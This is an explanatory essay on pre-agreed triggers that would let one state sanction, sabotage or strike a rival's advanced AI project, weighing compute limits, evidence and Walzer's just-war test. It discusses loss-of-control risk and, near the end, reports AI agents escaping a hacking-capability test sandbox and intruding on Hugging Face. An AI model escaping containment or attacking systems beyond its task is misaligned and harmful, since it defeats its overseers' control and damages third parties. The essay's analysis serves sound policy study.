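# Pre-agreed triggers for acting against another state's advanced AI development

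## What a pre-agreed trigger is

A pre-agreed trigger is an event that states agree in advance will permit a specified kind of action against the state responsible for it. In AI development, the event would be some step in a rival's effort to build a very advanced system, and the action could be anything from sanctions to a military strike. Strategists and AI safety researchers have proposed such triggers, but others doubt that they could be just, lawful or safe.

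Suppose two rival states, A and B, sign an agreement not to train any AI model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations. Eighteen months later, A's satellites photograph a large undeclared building in B with its own power station and rows of cooling equipment. An engineer who used to work there tells A's embassy that a training run has already passed the limit and is still going. B's government says the building is used for weather forecasting. A now has to work out what it is allowed to do and how much proof it needs before doing it.

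The limit in this example applies to training compute. Training is the stage at which computers adjust the numbers inside a model, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. AI chips are processors specialised for this arithmetic, and data centres are the buildings that house them. The figure of 10^24 FLOP comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The treaty would prohibit any training run above that figure. The researchers estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about four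 times as much.

Chips are measured here against the Nvidia H100, which performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision used for the count. At half that speed, ten thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, while sixteen would need about four years. So a limit on training compute is in practice a limit on what people do with very large collections of chips, which are hard to hide. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that rivals can probably see each other's projects as long as the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change.

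### Two grounds of fear

The limit is meant to hold off superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two separate reasons a state might fear a rival's attempt to build it. The rival could keep control of the system or lose control of it, and either outcome would threaten the survival of other states.

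The fear of dominance rests on the idea that superintelligence would speed up every kind of military research at once. A state that had it alone might learn to find an enemy's missile submarines, or build a missile defence that works, and so escape the retaliation that now deters it. This position is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They are far from sure it is possible, since the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to be met at once. The political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), also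 expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Even so, Patell and Guest worry that adversaries who perceive a severe threat may take extreme preventive action, whether or not the threat is real.

Another danger is that people lose control of an AI system. A modern system's behaviour comes out of training, and nobody can reliably tell from the finished model what it will do in circumstances unlike those it was trained on. The worry grows if AI systems take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine ten thousand copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human pace, and point out that even a tenfold overall speed-up would compress a decade of development into a year, with people less and less able to check the work. If a system then pursued goals nobody had chosen, it might be impossible to stop. Experts differ widely on how likely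 this is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the respondents, who had published at leading AI conferences, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at everything. Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics also doubt the speed, because brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production.

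It matters a good deal whether A fears that B will dominate its rivals or that B will lose control of its AI. Dominance would result from B's success and endanger its rivals. Loss of control would be a failure that also endangers B, which gives B its own reason to accept the limit. The two fears also call for different remedies. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could calm its adversaries by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. That might settle the fear of dominance, but B's good intentions don't help if B can't control its system. Better safety engineering in B could settle the fear of lost control but make the fear of dominance worse, because a system that reliably obeys B is more useful for dominating others. A limit on training compute covers both dangers only because it stops the project before anyone finds out which of them was real.

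The same fears explain why A and B might want a trigger attached to their limit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing. In one of the situations it maps, both would rather pause together than race together, but each is afraid of pausing while the other races on to a risky victory, and the temptation to sprint is strongest when the two are nearly level. A right to act if the other side breaks the pause is meant to make pausing less risky, but whether it does depends on exactly what the two states write down.

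### The five elements

Any trigger has to specify what event sets it off, how strong the evidence must be, who decides whether the event has happened, what response is then allowed, and who reviews the response afterwards. If an agreement leaves one of these out, the states will have to decide it during a crisis.

In the example, the event is a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP, by anyone, on the territory of A or B. Engineers on both sides can measure a numerical limit like this. But one participant in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observed that the more concrete a threshold is, the further it gets from the abstract risk people worry about, while a phrase such as "autonomous self-improvement" stays close to the risk but is very difficult to measure. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to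 reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP when A and B sign would take about 4 × 10^22 three years later, far below the limit. The two states therefore need a procedure for revising the limit, or they will end up enforcing one that no longer corresponds to the risk they fear.

The next element is the standard of evidence. Suppose the agreement requires two independent sources. A's photographs and its engineer may meet that requirement without showing that the trigger has been crossed. The photographs show a building, a power supply and a lot of cooling, but not what the chips inside are calculating, and chips that can train a new model can also run an old one for paying customers. The engineer may be mistaken, bitter or in someone's pay. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms (findings that a trigger has been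 crossed when it has not), but it also lets some real violations run to completion. The choice is harder for AI than it was for older weapons because, as Rendall and colleagues remark, AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles.

Someone then has to decide whether B has crossed the limit. If A decides alone, B must place a lot of trust in A's word. If A and B must decide together, B can veto a finding against itself. Suppose they instead appoint five engineers from third countries, who hear both sides and rule by majority within five days, while A keeps the choice of whether to respond. Five days is quick by diplomatic standards (Scher and colleagues give an accused state the same time just to explain itself), but ten thousand H100s starting from nothing would pass the limit in less than half that time. A finished model, unlike a centrifuge, can also be copied as a file and taken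 out of the building. A trigger that waits for the limit to be crossed may therefore permit action only when it is too late to achieve much. An earlier trigger, such as the discovery of an undeclared data centre, would be set off by more innocent facilities.

The fourth element is the response. Here A may stop chip exports and impose sanctions as soon as the panel finds against B. If B then refuses to admit inspectors and the run continues, A may carry out a cyber operation confined to that one data centre, but may not bomb it. Setting a maximum response is as essential to the trigger as permitting one, because otherwise A could use the breach to justify whatever it had already wanted to do.

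Last, after A has acted, the panel reviews whether the evidence held up and whether A stayed within the permitted response. If the building really did produce weather forecasts, A pays for the damage. The review cannot undo a mistake, but it gives A a reason to be careful before acting. It works only if A can neither block the panel nor refuse to pay, which is a strong assumption when both states are powerful.

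### Agreed triggers, red lines and tacit limits

A red line, in the narrower sense that matters here, is a limit that one state declares on its own, with a threat attached, whether or not the other side accepts it. Had A simply announced that it would disable any data centre in B that trained past 10^24 FLOP, B would have promised nothing and would have had no say over evidence or review. (The interviewed researchers used "red line" more loosely, for any threshold that sets off a large response from developers or governments.)

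Red lines and agreed triggers also differ in how clear they should be. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States adopt a strategy to deter theft and sabotage of its AI systems. The strategy would have a detailed, largely classified internal part and a public part kept "deliberately less specific". Vagueness can make sense for a threat, because a rival that does not know exactly where the line is may stay well back from it. An agreed trigger has to be specific, because B must know what it has promised not to do, and the engineers on the panel must be able to tell whether B has done it.

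A tacit limit is neither written down nor announced. B keeps its activity below some level because it expects A to respond if it goes higher, and A, seeing this, leaves B alone. Such limits require no negotiation and can last for years. But A and B may have different levels in mind without knowing it, and they may discover this only when A carries out an attack that it regards as enforcement and B regards as aggression.

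### The range of responses

Pre-emption is the use of force against an attack believed to be about to happen, while prevention is the use of force against a danger expected at some later, uncertain time. Most attacks on a data centre of the kind in the example would count as prevention, since a training run is not an attack and nobody can say when the harm would occur. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. Scher and colleagues write of "pre-emptive actions" to stop the development of superintelligence, many of which would be prevention under these definitions.

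A has many options short of force. The table lists the main responses, roughly in order of severity, and what each would mean if the alarm turned out to be false.

| Response | What A does | If the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, visa bans, export controls | Freezes assets, refuses entry, stops selling AI chips to B | A can lift the measures; B's lost trade and time remain lost |
| Cyber operation | Disrupts the training run from a distance | B can usually repair the damage, if it stayed inside the target |
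| Seizure | Takes chips bound for the site | A can return the chips, but B may already have answered |
| Military strike | Destroys the data centre or its power supply | A can pay for the building but not for the people killed |

Actions further down the table need stronger justification, only partly because they are harder to reverse. When A stops selling chips, it is mostly withholding something of its own, but breaking into B's computers or bombing B's buildings is acting against B's property on B's territory. The United Nations Charter forbids force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Sanctions can seriously harm ordinary people, but a strike may kill technicians and anyone living nearby, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build large data centres far from cities. A strike also risks a wider war, because in the first hour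 after an explosion B's leaders may be unable to tell a limited strike on one data centre from the start of a general attack.

Cyber operations are hard to place in this order because the label covers reading a company's messages, slowing a training run and wrecking a power plant. A reviewer can learn little from it about how much justification to demand. Hendrycks and colleagues use finer categories. Their ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. They want both sides to know the rungs in advance, so that neither mistakes one for another. An agreement that permitted "cyber measures" without specifying the allowed effects would leave the hardest part of the fourth element undefined.

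### Where things stand

No two states are publicly known to have agreed on such a trigger for AI. The September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), although the two governments planned a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel does not yet have a threshold for reporting. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two sides would have to agree on what is serious enough to report. Crossing such a threshold would call for a message rather than permit an attack.

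The two main proposals come from outside government. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a deterrence regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it. The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would permit sabotage, seizure or force against prohibited AI development if written conditions are met.

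## Walzer's test for striking first

If the panel finds that B has broken the limit, A still has to ask whether it would be right to use force. Moral philosophers have long argued over a version of this question, which is when a state may strike another that has not yet attacked it. Much of the modern debate starts from "Anticipations", a chapter in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer, an American political philosopher, treats states as having rights to territory and independence, much as people have rights to life and liberty. Aggression violates those rights, and under what he calls the legalist paradigm, only resistance to aggression can justify a war. The paradigm leaves very little room for anticipatory force, meaning force used before an attack has happened, and Walzer thinks it should leave somewhat more.

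### From reflex to foresight

Walzer places anticipatory attacks on a spectrum from reflex to free choice. The reflex end is represented by a standard from the Caroline affair. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying Canadian rebels. Britain called the raid self-defence. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that a state making this claim must show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". International lawyers tend to favour this standard, but Walzer finds it too narrow to be useful. It permits little more than throwing up one's arms at the last second, which nobody needs an argument to justify. Governments also often spend days or weeks agonising over whether to strike first, and Webster's standard would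 rule out any such strike because they had time to deliberate.

By this standard, A could never bomb a data centre over a training run, because five days of hearings before a panel already give it a moment for deliberation.

Preventive war is at the far end. From the seventeenth century onwards, European statesmen defended it by appeal to the balance of power, the idea that no state should grow strong enough to dominate the rest. Francis Bacon wanted rulers to watch their neighbours' territory and trade, and to fight any neighbour that grew too much before it attacked. Walzer reduces the case to two propositions. The first is that the balance preserves liberty in Europe and so is worth some sacrifice. The second is that fighting early, before the balance tips, is less harmful than fighting later at worse odds. One reply is that power is always shifting, so states that believe both propositions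 will fight all the time. Edmund Burke complained in 1760 that the balance had produced "innumerable and fruitless wars". Walzer finds this reply plausible but doesn't rest his case on it, because he thinks nobody could weigh the harms without knowing how the wars that never took place would have turned out.

Walzer turns instead to the War of the Spanish Succession, which contemporaries regarded as the model of a justified preventive war. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, writing in the 1750s, thought that states could attack a neighbour that had shown ambition or injustice, stood to gain a "formidable augmentation of power", and refused to give assurances. Louis XIV of France met all three conditions. He had a long record of expansion, the Spanish offered his grandson their throne in 1700, and he would not rule out the grandson one day inheriting France as well. Britain and its allies went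 to war, but Vattel himself conceded that their policy had turned out to be too suspicious. Walzer goes further and says that a gain in power cannot even begin to justify a war. He argues that France may not have planned the gain, since the Spanish had their own reasons for inviting the grandson, and that a refusal to make promises about the future shows at most a hope. Britain could have drawn closer to Austria and waited to see what Louis did.

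A state that fights a preventive war kills soldiers who may one day be a danger but who have so far threatened nobody and done only what they had every right to do. Walzer thinks this charge will always stand against such a state, so he rejects every purely preventive attack.

The fear that B will use superintelligence to dominate its rivals is close to the fear that sent Britain to war with Louis. Like Louis, B is about to gain a great deal of power and won't give assurances. On Walzer's reasoning, A has no ground for war yet, and the engineers in B's data centre have an even stronger claim to safety than the French infantry had, because they aren't soldiers. A defender of early action could reply that no alliance would balance a superintelligence as Britain and Austria might have balanced France. That may well be true, and it would make waiting more dangerous for A than it was for Britain,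 but A would still know nothing new about what B intends.

### Sufficient threat

Walzer draws his line between the two ends, at what he calls the point of "sufficient threat". The phrase covers three conditions, and a state needs all of them before it may strike first:

- The other side has shown a manifest intent to injure.
- It has reached "a degree of active preparation that makes that intent a positive danger".
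- Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly magnifies the risk.

Walzer contrasts each of these criteria with one of Vattel's. Vattel accepted a record of ambition as a sign of intent, but Walzer requires signs that are current and particular. For Walzer, growth in power counts as preparation only if it is preparation for war. He also holds that waiting is dangerous when the danger is getting worse now, not merely when a state refuses to give promises about the future. He cannot say how long a period of threat may last, only that a state in one can still make choices but feels them narrowing.

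In Walzer's account, political leaders' boasts and rants don't amount to a threat unless they back them with something material. Insults and provocations don't justify war. Even minor violence may fall short of a threat, since it can be a way to keep a quarrel within bounds. Alliances, mobilisations, troop movements, border incursions and naval blockades count as threats in some circumstances but not others.

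### The Six Day War

Walzer tests these conditions on the war of June 1967, which began with an Israeli strike on Egypt. In mid-May, Soviet officials spread reports that Israel was massing forces on the Syrian border. United Nations observers quickly confirmed that the reports were false, but on 14 May Egypt put its forces on maximum alert and began to build up troops in the Sinai. Four days later it expelled the United Nations force stationed there. On 22 May President Nasser announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and a week later he declared that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Jordan agreed to place its army under Egyptian command in a war, as Syria had already done. Iraq then announced that it was joining them, and Israel attacked the next day, 5 June.

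Egypt's closing of the straits is the chapter's closest example of a state crossing a trigger. After the Suez War of 1956, other states recognised the straits as an international waterway, and Israel declared, then and many times afterwards, that it would regard their closure as a cause of war. Israel declared this red line alone, so it was not an agreed trigger, but the wider recognition of the waterway gave it more standing than a bare threat. Israel could therefore have argued that the war began with the closure on 22 May and that its own attack two weeks later was only the first fighting in it. Walzer does not let this argument settle the matter, because the Israeli cabinet was still debating whether to fight after 22 May, and because the start of violence is "a crucial moral event" that needs its own justification whatever went before. He therefore also weighs Nasser's speech, the new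 alliances and the state of the two armies before he finds in Israel's favour.

The makeup of the two armies mattered because of Walzer's condition on waiting. Egypt had a large force of long-service regulars that could stay on the border indefinitely. Israel could match it only by calling up reservists, who could not remain in uniform for long, so delay hurt Israel but had little effect on Egypt. Diplomacy was failing because the Western powers would not put pressure on Egypt. Walzer argues that Israel would have been open to attack at any time if it had accepted the new position.

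Walzer also concedes that Egypt probably did not intend to begin the war, and that Nasser would have counted it a great victory to keep the straits closed and his army in place without fighting. He still calls the Israeli strike "a clear case of legitimate anticipation". He draws from it the general rule that states may use force in the face of threats of war whenever failing to do so would seriously risk their territorial integrity or political independence.

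The concession makes the condition on intent much weaker than it sounds. If Nasser did not mean to attack, his intent to injure must have been something else, and Walzer says it was an intent to put Israel in danger. Walzer adds that Nasser's military moves served no more limited goal, but he has just said that Nasser would have welcomed a victory without a war, which is a more limited goal. The threat to destroy Israel also applied only if war broke out. The verdict therefore depends on whether deliberately exposing a country to attack counts as intending to injure it. If it does, A could try to argue that B intends to injure it, because B has knowingly left A exposed to attack, even though B plans no attack itself.

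The Oxford philosopher David Rodin describes the facts differently from Walzer. In an interview with William Gildea, *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?* (2026), he said there was very good intelligence that Israel's neighbours were about to attack. On that account, the strike was ordinary pre-emption. The case supports loosening the legalist paradigm only if Walzer is right that no attack was coming.

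### What an agreed limit adds

Walzer does not count the military preparation that goes on in any arms race as a threat, "unless it violates some formally or tacitly agreed-upon limit". He does not expand on this exception, but it is the part of the chapter most directly relevant to a trigger agreement.

The exception probably exists because A can normally learn very little from B's build-up, since B can innocently explain it by pointing out that A is building too. Once both have promised to stop at a certain point, B can go past it only by breaking its word, and putting the computers in an undeclared building shows that it did so knowingly. Unlike Louis XIV's good fortune in Spain, such a breach is B's own choice.

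The argument in favour of the agreement can be set out in steps:

1. A may strike first only if B has shown an intent to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and has made waiting much more dangerous for A.
2. A military build-up does not count as a threat unless it violates an agreed limit.
3. A and B have agreed on a limit to training compute, and B has knowingly gone past it.
4. So A may count the training run as evidence of a threat, which it could not have done without the agreement.

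Walzer was writing about military preparation, and B's model may have no military purpose, so the two states would have to say in their agreement that they regard a run above the limit as equally serious. Walzer's "unless" also implies that a build-up within the limit is no threat, but it does not imply that every build-up beyond the limit is one, so the conclusion is only that the run may count as a threat.

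A would need much more than this before it could use force:

5. B may have broken the limit for profit or prestige, or because it suspected A of cheating, and none of these is an intent to injure A.
6. Training a powerful model is not yet preparing to use it against anyone.
7. The run may fail, or B may stop it under sanctions or let inspectors in, so waiting need not greatly raise the risk.
8. So the breach alone does not meet the three conditions, and A needs further evidence on each of them.

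Walzer writes that "it is not possible to put together a list" of acts threatening enough to justify war, because the significance of what a state does depends on the context. A trigger agreement looks like such a list. Suppose a group of universities in B miscounts its computing, exceeds 10^24 FLOP by three per cent and reports the error itself. Then suppose B's army exceeds the limit by the same amount at an underground site, during a crisis over a disputed island, while B's leaders talk of settling accounts with A. The engineers on the panel would record the same breach in both cases.

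A and B can avoid this problem if their agreement lists breaches but leaves open whether a particular breach is a threat. But then the panel's finding cannot be the last step before force. Somebody would also have to judge B's intentions and the risk of waiting, and the panel's five engineers are poorly placed to do that. The agreement could not set a deadline for peaceful measures either. Walzer prefers measures short of war wherever they seem likely to work nearly as well, but he denies that anyone can stipulate in advance how long a state must try them. In 1967 the time limit came from the difference between Egypt's regulars and Israel's reservists, and two other armies would have faced a different limit or none. A clause allowing A to act after a fixed number of days would treat every breach as equally urgent.

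Walzer's test mostly does not constrain milder responses, because it applies to the decision to go to war and its strictness comes from what he says about killing. A kills nobody by ending chip sales to B. A cyber operation that halts one training run may also kill nobody, in which case his main objection to preventive war is much weaker. But the operation still violates B's independence and may start a war that does kill people.

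### Critics of the condition on intent

The legal philosopher David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), disagrees with Walzer about why preventive war is wrong. Luban values a rule against using force first mainly because it prevents wars, and he gives less weight to the rights of states. He argues that a general permission to strike at distant dangers would make wars too frequent and too routine, but that the same reasoning allows a state, under certain conditions, to fight a preventive war against a serious threat from a rogue state. Rogue states are presumably few, so this exception would not multiply wars as a general permission would.

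This lets a regime's character count as part of the evidence of a threat, for which Walzer accepts only current and particular signs. Walzer's best reply is that Europe has already tried this. Louis XIV's France was as close to a rogue state as any in the eighteenth century, and even Vattel came to think the allies had been too suspicious of it. Henry Shue (2005), who read Luban as largely defending the Bush administration's policy, asked whether that policy would make the world safer or more dangerous for the United States. An argument from consequences has to answer that question, which is hard to do. Randall Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, uses game-theory simulations to argue that letting every nation fight preventive wars need not lead to more wars. Rodin told Gildea that he doubts anyone has good enough evidence to settle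 the question either way.

In any case, Luban's exception would not help A much. If A and B are both leading powers, each may call the other a rogue state, and neither will accept the label. Luban also leaves out threats whose gravity does not depend on deliberate acts by the target, so the exception may not cover the danger that B loses control of its system.

Rodin criticizes Walzer's test as too permissive. He holds that everyone has a right not to be attacked, and keeps it until they take some wrongful step towards violating someone else's. In an example he gave Gildea, a man who has been having an affair with a violently jealous husband's wife watches the husband go through some papers. The man knows with near certainty that the husband is about to find a letter and turn murderous, but he may not kill him while he is only reading. By contrast, suppose someone starts a killing machine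 that will not reach its victim for a year. The victim may act at once if there will be no later chance to stop the machine, because the attacker has already set the attack going. Like Walzer, Rodin does not require the attack to be close in time, but he does require the attacker to have already begun the wrong.

B's training run is not much like the machine, because B still has to decide what to do with the model when the run ends. Until then, B resembles the husband with a dangerous temper and an unopened letter.

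Rodin also argues against treating intent and preparation together as a wrong that permits force. If they were such a wrong, a state that published a doctrine of preventive war and equipped its forces to carry it out would have committed it, and its enemy could strike first. But if the enemy may strike first, the enemy's own preparations are rightful, and the original state had no ground for its doctrine. Rodin calls this the conspiracy paradox. He aims it at the American national security strategy of 2002 and at defences of the 2026 war against Iran, but it also applies to Walzer's first two conditions and to any agreement under which A trains a unit to disable B's data centres.

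Walzer could answer that he never relied on intent and preparation alone, since he also requires that waiting greatly magnify the risk, but this does not help when both sides would lose by waiting. An agreement may offer a better answer. Rodin objects that when two frightened states each arm because of the other, nobody can identify the act that upset the balance between them. If both have accepted a limit, the first to cross it has done something observable and wrong, and B knew when it signed that A was ready to enforce the limit. But B's breach would still not be the beginning of an attack. Rodin requires a step towards violating A's right not to be attacked, and breaking a promise about computing, though wrong, is not such a step.

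It is unclear how far cases of two people in a house can guide states. Rodin himself had earlier argued against explaining national defence through individual self-defence, because soldiers in a defensive war may kill enemies who pose no imminent threat to anyone, such as soldiers who are asleep. Jeff McMahan's *War as Self-Defense* (2004) tries to rebut him. If Rodin's objection holds, the jealous husband case shows less about war than it seems to.

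### How sure a state must be

Walzer asks that the intent to injure be manifest, but he doesn't say how strong the evidence must be. Dipert's account centres on this question. He thinks the morality of striking first depends on the extent of the threat and how well the state can know about it. He considers a preventive attack permissible if there is a substantial threat to the nation's existence, an attack will eventually come, that attack would be unjustified, and waiting until after the enemy strikes first would seriously increase the risk. The state must also have strong and objective grounds for believing each of these.

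Dipert distinguishes between a right decision and a right act. Well-founded beliefs are enough to make the decision to attack right, but the attack itself is justified only if those beliefs are also true. Suppose A had excellent evidence against the building in B, disabled it, and then discovered that it really had been producing weather forecasts. A's leaders would have decided reasonably, but A would still have wronged B. That is a good reason for the agreement to make A pay for the damage even when nobody in A was careless.

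To show that the date of an attack doesn't matter, Dipert imagines a neighbour who has attacked your family before, has sworn to do it again, and has just acquired a mortar. No police will come, you have no defence once the firing starts, and you don't know whether that will be tomorrow or next month. Dipert thinks you may attack first. Walzer would surely agree, because the neighbour has declared his intent and acquired the weapon, and waiting could be fatal. Walzer compares a threatened state to a person hunted by someone who has announced that he will kill him, and says that such a person may surprise his hunter. The two disagree only when a state knows that an attack will come but can see no present sign of it. Walzer's best reply is that a state with solid knowledge of this kind will usually have got it from present signs.

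Walzer and Dipert disagree more sharply about urgency. Dipert thinks Walzer's condition on waiting follows from the requirement of knowledge and is not a separate moral requirement. This has some appeal, because a state that already knows has less reason to wait for more information. But waiting also gives the other side time to change its mind. In Walzer's account of 1967, diplomacy mattered because it might have ended the crisis, whether or not it taught Israel anything about Egypt. Dipert's own condition on delay is also easier to meet, because he compares striking now with striking after the enemy's first blow, while Walzer compares striking now with everything else the state might do in the meantime.

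A would have trouble meeting even Dipert's test, because it would need strong grounds for believing that B will attack, and it may know only that B is training a model. Dipert expects more preventive wars to meet his threshold as technologies for gathering information improve, but A would learn little from better satellites about what B wants the model for.

Ezekiel Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* (2023), would replace imminence with certainty. He describes two cases in which a state must strike immediately to repel an attack. In the first, it has a 5 per cent chance of being attacked in three days; in the second, it has a 95 per cent chance of being attacked in ten years. Vergara thinks that a theory based on imminence permits force in the wrong case, the first. He suggests that philosophers show what Derek Parfit called the bias towards the near, caring less about things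 because they are further off. More distant attacks are usually less certain, but on this view only the uncertainty should count.

Vergara counts Walzer among the philosophers who require imminence, citing his remark early in the chapter that states may resist violence that is "imminent but not actual". But Walzer makes that remark before he revises the paradigm, and by the end of the chapter he no longer requires an imminent attack. A five per cent chance of war on Thursday would probably fail his test because there is no manifest intent. The ten-year case is harder for him, though he could reply that a forecast, however good, is not something the other state has done. Vergara admits that such knowledge may be unattainable in practice and leaves open how much certainty is enough. He rejects preventive war, by which he means war against uncertain threats.

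His remarks on signals are more useful to A than the two cases. Buying a knife is poor evidence that someone is an attacker, because most people who buy knives never attack anyone, but reaching for one while shouting threats is very good evidence. A breached compute limit falls somewhere between the two. A would need to know how often states that break such limits go on to attack to say where, and there is no history to show that. The best A and B can do is choose a limit that a state with peaceful purposes would have little reason to cross in secret.

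### Waiting and risk

Some critics think Walzer lets danger justify a first strike too easily. *Risking aggression*, a paper on just war theory, argues that communities may prepare against aggression but must not start a war, and that some risk of attack is "the price for global peace". Walzer agrees that states must accept ordinary risk. But he also says there are "threats with which no nation can be expected to live", and his judgement on 1967 depends on that claim. No formula marks the point where ordinary risk becomes such a threat, and words like "seriously" and "greatly" in his test leave a lot to the judgement of the leaders who apply it.

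Leaders can abuse words like these. Laurie Calhoun objected that people use the language of just war to excuse what they ought to condemn. In *Michael Walzer Responds*, Walzer agreed and said that the same is true of all moral language, including hers. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it does little to reassure B. B would gain more from an agreement under which A does not judge the evidence itself.

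Dipert reports that Walzer argued in the autumn of 2002 that his criteria did not then permit a war against Iraq, but would if Iraq did not yield to further economic and diplomatic pressure. Iraq was already in breach of the Security Council's orders to disarm and cooperate with inspectors, so Walzer evidently did not think that breaking a formal limit was enough. His judgement depended largely on his condition about waiting. If Dipert's report is correct, the second half of that judgement is less reassuring, because Walzer's criteria would have allowed continued defiance to justify a war over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

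Inspections can change how dangerous it is to wait. Rodin told Gildea that preventing Iran from getting a nuclear weapon was a legitimate aim, but that the American war of 2026 was not necessary to achieve it, because the agreement under President Obama had limited enrichment and let both sides see what was happening. As long as a similar agreement between A and B worked, it would make force harder to justify. If B then expelled the inspectors, A would have a better case that waiting had become dangerous, though it would still have to meet the other parts of Walzer's test.

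In *Risky Business* (2020), Jamal Nabulsi builds on Vattel, Walzer and Luban to propose that anticipatory war can count as self-defence, but only when it forestalls a threat that poses a "sufficient risk" to the state, and that it is otherwise aggression. Risk in its ordinary sense depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. If a terrible enough outcome can make up for a low probability, a modest chance that superintelligence would destroy a country might pass the test long before anyone could show that B meant harm.

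Walzer would reply that a risk is not yet a threat. In his view, a state is under threat only if someone is threatening it, and he considers what the other side is doing as well as how bad the outcome could be. By this standard, a frightening estimate alone would not justify attacking B. But Walzer excludes natural disasters from his definition of a threat, and his three conditions do not cover an AI system that B built without hostile intent and can no longer control.

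## Responding to dangerous activity or to feared capability

Even if A cannot show that B intends to harm it, A can point to what B is doing. Most people would sooner let a state stop a rival's dangerous activity than strike at a capability the rival might one day abuse. Whether A can rely on that difference depends on what its agreement with B names as the trigger.

### What a trigger can name

A trigger can be harm that is already under way, conduct that creates a present risk, or a capability that someone might misuse later. Conduct creates a present risk if it could lead to harm without anyone making a further bad decision. Drunk driving does this, whereas a sober person who buys a fast car only gains a capability they might misuse later.

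| What the trigger names | Example | What A observes | What A has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm under way | An AI system is disabling computers in A's hospitals | The damage | Whose system it is, and whether it will continue |
| Conduct that creates a present risk | B runs a powerful, untested model with an open internet connection | The act | How likely harm is, and how bad it would be |
| Feared capability | B collects enough chips to train a far more powerful model | The chips and the building | That B will train the model, and will then misuse it or lose control of it |

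A's uncertainty grows quickly when one inference rests on another. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B's chips will produce a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that B would then misuse it or lose control of it. Even if both guesses are right, a strike on the chips would prevent a disaster in only one case out of ten. If each guess is double the true figure, it would prevent one in only one case out of forty.

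### Six cases

An AI system that is breaking into A's networks is doing harm, and A may plainly defend itself by cutting the system off, but A may not know whose system it is. In July 2026 several AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had got out of a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had not known its agents were responsible until Hugging Face went public. Open Forum's *Running amok* reports that Hugging Face at first suspected a deliberate attack by an AI laboratory, presumably a Chinese one. If a government made the same guess about a rival during a crisis, five days would be long enough to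 act on it.

Suppose that B expels the inspectors from a data centre and A's satellites then show its power use rising. A knows that both events happened and that B chose the first, but it can only infer that the chips are training a new model and that B sent the inspectors away to hide this. B may have caught one of them spying, and the chips may be using the extra power to serve paying customers. The expulsion takes away A's means of finding out whether B is doing something dangerous, but it doesn't endanger anyone itself. It is therefore a good reason to demand the inspectors' return and impose sanctions until B complies, but a poor reason to attack the building.

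A knows much more if B openly declares a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP and invites inspectors to watch. A can then observe the breach exactly and has to infer only the danger. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit of 10^24 FLOP because, as they admit, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They would also require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Because the limit is a safety margin, developers can exceed it without endangering anybody. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for instance, took about five times as much computation as the limit would allow. A may penalise B for breaking its promise, but the size of the run alone does not establish a present risk.

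The fourth case involves no breach. A company in B keeps every training run below the limit, but uses thousands of copies of its existing models to design better ones. A may learn of this from the company's publications. A fears the rapid speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before any system can automate AI research, and they cite independent experts whose median estimates of when that will happen range from 2028 to 2033. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, since AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering. That makes it very hard to say where ordinary engineering stops and the feared speed-up starts. If A considers automated research as dangerous as a huge training run, it should ask B to amend the agreement, because it can't fairly attack B for something that both of them left lawful.

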